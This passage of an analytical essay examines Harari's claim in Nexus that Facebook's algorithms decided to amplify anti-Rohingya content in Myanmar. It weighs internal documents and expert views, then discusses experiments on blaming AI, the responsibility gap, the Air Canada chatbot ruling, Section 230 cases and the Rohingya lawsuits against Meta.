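Other documents concern Facebook in general. In July 2019 an employee estimated that the company acted against about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. The employee who wrote in August 2019 about compelling evidence against Facebook's core mechanics added that if the company took a hands-off approach, it would be "actively (if not necessarily consciously)" promoting such material. According to a post of 11 December 2019, content goes viral "because we intentionally encourage it for business reasons". Its author asked what happens when virality reaches places where people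 are ready to believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups, and answered, "The honest answer is we don't know." On 9 March 2020 another employee wrote that the ranking scores were "ultimately under our control".

These employees knew the software well, and they described its output as something Facebook did. But for the period before and during the massacres, Amnesty relies on the 2016 research, the story of the stickers and witnesses' memories. One witness, an aid worker it calls Michael, remembered that angry reactions seemed to get the most engagement in 2017 and that "nobody who was promoting peace or calm" appeared in the news feed. His memory fits the extra weight Facebook gave to angry reactions that year. However, he was one observer speaking five years later, and he couldn't have known what the feed would have looked like without ranking.

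So Amnesty has good grounds for its conclusion that the algorithms amplified anti-Rohingya content, though it can't say by how much.

Facebook's later record suggests that both its moderation and its recommendations remained weak. Facebook banned Min Aung Hlaing in 2018 and the army as a whole after the coup of February 2021. A month after the second ban, the campaign group Global Witness found the platform still recommending pages with pro-army content that broke its rules. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) assessed 232 hateful posts on Facebook. The company deleted about half of them during the study, but most of the others stayed up even after the researchers reported them.

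### Did Facebook matter less than Harari suggests?

In *Is now the most exciting point in human history?*, a review of *Nexus* for the Spectator, Ball (2024) objects that experts, whom he doesn't name, generally think misinformation on Facebook played a smaller part in the massacres than Harari suggests.

Specialists on Myanmar give him partial support. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, judged in June 2012 that inflammatory talk online was unlikely to have been decisive in that year's violence in Rakhine because so few people had internet access, which was no longer true by 2017. In 2020, Rio thought it difficult to tie events in northern Rakhine to individual posts, but she wrote that the Facebook campaigns of the army and Ma Ba Tha "undoubtedly played a part" in making the crackdown possible, citing the public's overwhelming support for the army at the time. Madden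 had warned the company for years, but still told Frontline that it was "hard to assess exactly" what the News Feed algorithm had done.

They all say Facebook was an important help to a campaign that other people planned and carried out, and they are more cautious about the ranking algorithm than about the platform as a whole. Ball is right if he is objecting to Harari's emphasis on the algorithm, but their work gives little support to a broader claim that Facebook hardly mattered.

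Ball also argues that human decisions were behind Facebook's unwillingness to change its recommendation engine or hire enough moderators. The staffing figures support his claim about moderators. There is less evidence from before August 2017 that anyone refused to change recommendations for Myanmar, because the people who warned the company mostly asked for other things.

To estimate the ranking algorithm's share, a researcher would need records of how hateful posts reached their viewers in 2016 and 2017, whether through the ranked feed, a recommendation, an advertisement or a friend's message, and would have to work out what the same people would have seen in a feed sorted by time. Facebook traced where the views of Wirathu's video came from in 2020, but it hasn't said publicly whether it still has comparable records for 2017. When Amnesty International asked in 2022 about the period before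 the massacres, Meta declined to answer because of pending lawsuits.

Connecting those extra views to killings would be harder still. A study of Rwanda linked radio to killings by comparing villages that could and couldn't receive a hate station, and it found 65–77% more killings where the signal reached. In Myanmar the army directed the operation centrally, so soldiers might have burned a village whatever its neighbours had read on Facebook. The public support that Rio describes was national, so a comparison between villages would miss it. Nobody appears to have an estimate for Myanmar, and only Meta is likely to have the data needed to begin one.

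### What staff chose and what they knew

No document made public so far shows that anyone at Facebook wanted hatred of the Rohingya to spread. But staff chose to rank posts by engagement, to pay publishers for clicks, and to serve millions of people with only a handful of reviewers who could read their language. The shortage of reviewers left a great deal of Burmese hate speech online, and this harm required no decision by an algorithm.

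Staff also had repeated warnings that hateful posts were spreading fast and could get people killed, as had happened in Mandalay in 2014. Someone had mentioned genocide to employees by March 2015. The company's own researchers had found by 2016 that its recommendations helped extremist groups to grow, and by January 2017 it had heard that people were exploiting the platform systematically. The kind of harm was familiar, though the evidence doesn't show that anyone foresaw the scale of what the army would do.

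That leaves a fairly small set of results that the software produced and that nobody at the company seems to have foreseen. The best example is the extra reach of posts with peace stickers. The software also chose which users saw which posts, as Harari says. But by August 2017 Facebook had been warned for more than four years about the sort of material that was spreading, and it had the power to change the overall pattern. Harari's claim that the algorithms made decisions "by themselves" is therefore reasonable for individual posts, but much less so for that pattern.

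## Does calling an algorithm an agent let its owner escape responsibility?

In *Nexus*, Harari accuses technology companies of dodging responsibility, which his critics fear his language helps them do. A few pages after the Myanmar passage, under the heading "Taking Responsibility", he writes that these companies shift it to customers and voters, or to politicians and regulators. Their excuse, as he paraphrases it, is that they are only a platform, that they do what customers want and voters permit, and that anyone who objects can leave or pass a law. He calls this "either naive or disingenuous". He argues that the companies help to form the wishes they claim to obey and spend heavily to block such laws, including close to $70 million on American lobbying in 2022. *Reflections on Chapter 6 of Harari's Nexus*, a hostile blog post, accuses Harari himself of leaning on platitudes such as "the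 customer is always right", but he quotes that slogan to attack it.

His verdict on Myanmar is milder. After the story of the two monks, he notes that human managers set the algorithms' goal. He puts most of the blame on people like Wirathu, the army's chiefs and the leaders of the Rohingya armed group, and some on Facebook's engineers and executives, for building the software, letting it have too much power and not keeping it in check. But he insists that the algorithms are to blame too, even if their share is only 1 percent. The critics have a point about emphasis, since he gives the company's share one sentence and the algorithms' share most of a paragraph. Harari also says that the executives barely knew the Rohingya existed, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings Facebook had been getting about Myanmar since 2012.

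He is much harder on the company in chapter 8, where he complains that platform managers blame human nature for the hatred on their sites and ignore how their algorithms encourage it. He goes through the leaked documents, the lone Burmese-speaking reviewer of 2014 and the payments to clickbait sites. He concludes that the companies didn't consciously set out to flood the world with fake news and outrage, but "this is exactly what they perpetrated" by telling their algorithms to maximise engagement.

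In interviews about the book, Harari turned this into a rule about liability. A user who posts a hateful conspiracy theory is responsible for the post, and a company is responsible if its algorithm pushes that post to millions of people. Harari had already called for prison terms for executives who let bots pass as humans, as *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail' for letting A.I. bots* (Mollman, 2023) reported. He would have no reason to want them jailed if he blamed the bots instead.

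He went further in a 2026 interview with the Slovenian weekly Mladina, *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo*, saying that the big technology companies hold enormous economic, political and cultural power although they represent nobody and are accountable to no one, and that some openly want to use that power to build an empire. A Spanish interview by the same journalist, *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les* (Abe, 2026), took its headline from his charge that such companies don't care about compassion, empathy or democracy. Evidently seeing no conflict with his criticism of the companies, he also told Mladina that AI systems are actors and not tools, and that an algorithm now does the job of the editor who used to choose the front page.

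Harari shares a version of his critics' concern, since he is willing to call an AI an agent but wary of making it a legal person. According to Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026), he treated legal personhood for AI as a high-stakes choice because it could shift accountability away from human actors.

Harari doesn't seem to have replied to Margaryan or Electe, or to anyone else who says that his wording protects the companies. The closest he comes is a passage in *Nexus* about readers who will insist that everything the algorithms did came from engineers' code and executives' business models. He answers that soldiers are shaped by their genes and follow orders, yet still make independent decisions. This supports his claim that algorithms make decisions, but he doesn't say there whether it reduces the company's blame. The comparison suggests that it doesn't, since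 a general who orders a massacre, or who knows of one and does nothing to stop it, is guilty however independently his soldiers behaved. But a court can also punish the soldiers, and it can't punish an algorithm, so nobody will be punished for whatever share of the blame Harari gives the software.

### Editors and printers

Harari's comparison of the algorithms to newspaper editors also has legal consequences for the algorithms' owners. A printer can plead that the words were someone else's, but someone defamed by a newspaper can usually sue the company that publishes it. If Facebook's software works like an editor, Facebook can't use the printer's defense.

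Facebook has defended itself in ways that make its software sound passive, not by claiming that an algorithm decides things. The subtitle of its *You and the Algorithm* (2021), "It Takes Two to Tango", makes the user a partner in whatever the feed shows. *Attributing Responsibility to Big Tech for Mass Atrocity*, a scholarly article that discusses Myanmar, describes Meta's position as the view that toxic speech comes mostly from rogue users, and that the company hosts it but neither endorses nor creates it. On this view, Meta's only fault is that it failed to anticipate such speech and remove it quickly. The article calls the view misleading, as Harari does. He was provoked to say that the software acts because the company made it sound passive.

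### Whom do people blame?

Readers who see "the algorithms decided" might still blame the company less. Minjoo Joo tested a similar idea in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, published in PLOS ONE in 2024. Joo gave people accounts of harm based on real events involving AI, measured how far they saw the AI as having a humanlike mind, and in two further studies changed the descriptions to make it seem more or less humanlike. People who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. They also blamed the company less when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

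Those results are a problem for both sides. The effect the critics predict appeared only when the questionnaire treated blame as a fixed total, so that any blame given to the AI reduced the blame left for others. Harari's remark about 1 percent invites readers to think of blame that way.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (iScience, 2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested whether calling software an agent changes whom people hold responsible. They used the case of a portrait made with AI that sold at Christie's for $432,500. They described the software to some participants as a tool that an artist used and to others as an agent that created the work. The agent description led participants to see the software as more humanlike and to assign less responsibility to the artist and more to the technology's developers. This supports the critics' belief that wording matters, but it is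 less clear whether it supports their prediction about Facebook, which both built the ranking algorithm and used it.

Avoiding the word "agent" may not stop people from shifting responsibility to an AI. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Louis Longin and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge car accidents in which the driver had either an AI warning system or a simple mechanical one. Participants regarded both systems as tools, but still gave the AI some of the responsibility and the mechanical system almost none.

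A company can also benefit when people see no mind in its software. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies about sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less inclined to hold the organisation responsible. This was because they didn't think an algorithm could have a prejudiced motive. If the same holds for hate speech, a reader who sees Facebook's ranker as mere machinery might be more forgiving of Facebook than one who thinks the ranker made a choice.

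*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published by Nils Köbis and colleagues in Nature in 2025, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, but no more than 16% were when they could have a machine report it and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie. An instruction to increase engagement similarly lets a manager ask for a result without specifying the unpleasant means, though nothing in the study shows that Facebook's managers gave the instruction for that reason.

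None of these experiments tested a social-media feed or used Harari's sentences. They offer a plausible mechanism for the critics' objection, but they don't measure how much *Nexus* has changed anyone's opinion of Meta.

### The responsibility gap

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability in a society that depends on software. Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control its behavior. Matthias pointed out that a learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so its maker and its operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. He thought it would be unjust to blame either of them, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Society would then have to give up such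 machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

Any responsibility gap at Facebook was narrow. No employee could have predicted which hateful post would reach which user in Mandalay, but the company ran the ranking algorithm every day, measured the results and could change the weights whenever it liked. Responsibility for harm usually doesn't require foreseeing the details. The owner of a dog that has bitten three people has to keep it enclosed, even without knowing whom it might bite next. By August 2017, Facebook had heard enough about hate speech in Myanmar to be in roughly the same position.

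A 2017 essay in The Frailest Thing was more pessimistic than Matthias. It took up a Wired headline about who would take responsibility for Facebook and answered that "no one will", because technological systems and the ideology behind them are machines for evading responsibility. The essay describes an arrangement that suits the company, whereas Matthias described a problem with software that learns. A firm can create much of its own responsibility gap by leaving nobody in particular in charge of the consequences.

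Another, simpler reply is that people can share blame without dividing it. Suppose two people push a boulder onto a road, and neither could have moved it alone. Each is fully to blame for the crash that follows, even though the other helped. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman defended this view of shared responsibility in the 1980s, and many legal systems apply something similar when they let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. On this view, Harari could give the algorithm as much blame as he liked and Meta would be just as responsible as before. His percentages were therefore a mistake, because they suggest that blaming the algorithm more means blaming Meta less.

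### Courts and autonomous software

Air Canada made an argument very like the one the critics fear. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that Moffatt could claim the discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay, and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Small-claims rulings like this don't bind other courts, but the reasoning was conventional.

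The airline's use of the word "agents" was particularly odd, because in law an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and the principal is bound by what the agent does with the principal's authority. Employers are likewise liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. If a court accepted that a ranking algorithm was Facebook's agent in this sense, Facebook would still be liable. Courts generally treat software as an instrument instead, and its output as the act of the company that runs it, so the company is responsible either way.

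The excuse would work better if the law made the software a legal person with its own liability. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" who would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, partly because they thought it would let manufacturers escape responsibility, and the Commission did not adopt the idea. California, by contrast, has since January 2026 barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

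### Section 230 and the editor

Platforms in the United States have a better defence than claiming that their algorithms act autonomously. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information someone else supplied. *Nexus* criticises the companies for fighting to keep it. The rule also undermines the comparison between algorithms and newspaper editors, at least in American courts, since a newspaper is liable for its editor's choices because it is the publisher.

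Lawyers have therefore argued about whether a recommendation is still the user's information or something the platform does itself. *Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together* (Matias, 2023) described the case that many people expected to settle this. Islamic State terrorists killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015, and her father sought to hold Google responsible for YouTube recommendations that he said had radicalised the killers. The Supreme Court avoided the question in May 2023. It ruled in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that the platforms had not knowingly helped the terrorists. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and that, once they were running, the companies had at most "stood back and watched". In this case, treating the algorithms as neutral equipment protected the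 companies.

Two appeals courts then disagreed about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, died after trying a "blackout challenge" when TikTok recommended a video of it to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, in August 2024, the court in Philadelphia held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims over it. In *M.P. v. Meta*, in February 2025, the court in Richmond ruled on a suit by the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people Dylann Roof murdered in a Charleston church in 2015. She said Facebook's algorithm had fed Roof the racist material that radicalised him. The judges held that arranging and ranking other people's posts is ordinary publishing work, which Section 230 covers even when software does it. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in October 2025,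 so whether Section 230 applies still depends on where a victim sues.

Harari's rule that a company is liable for what its algorithm promotes is close to the Philadelphia court's position. But the court reached that position by treating the recommendation as TikTok's speech, without finding that the algorithm was an agent.

A platform whose feed is its own speech may also claim free-speech protection under the First Amendment. Harari's description of algorithms as agents could weaken that claim, because the more independently an algorithm decides, the harder it is for its owner to claim to be speaking through it. *Machine Manipulation*, a law review note, considers whether an editor that uses AI to exercise its discretion should get the same protection as a human one. According to its subtitle, an AI editor does not serve First Amendment values. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly suggested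 in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024 that if a platform's owners let an AI choose the content, the result may be too remote from any human's expression for the Constitution to protect it.

### Design verdicts and the Rohingya suits

The largest recent legal victories against the platforms rested on claims that their products were badly designed or that they had deceived the public. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over features that a young woman said had addicted her as a child. It awarded her a total of $6 million and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of children on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. Neither jury had to decide whether an algorithm is an agent, and neither case concerned how platforms rank hateful political posts.

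Rohingya refugees had tried the product argument earlier. In December 2021 they sued Meta in California for more than $150 billion, claiming that Facebook's design was defective and the company had been negligent. They asked the court to apply Myanmar's law if Meta invoked Section 230, since Myanmar has no equivalent immunity. Lawyers in London notified the company of a parallel British claim. Young refugees in Bangladesh had also asked Facebook to pay for a $1 million education project in their camps, but the company refused, saying it doesn't directly engage in philanthropy.

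The Rohingya refugees can blame Facebook without a theory of machine agency. In Tech Policy Press' *Rohingya Refugees Seek Reparations from Facebook*, one refugee recalled neighbours who had been good to the Rohingya until they saw posts against them every day, and said that Facebook had failed to remove those posts. Harari thinks it too mild to accuse Facebook only of omission, but the refugee still holds the company responsible. A federal judge dismissed the California case because the plaintiffs had sued too late, and they appealed. No court has held Meta liable for its part in the violence.
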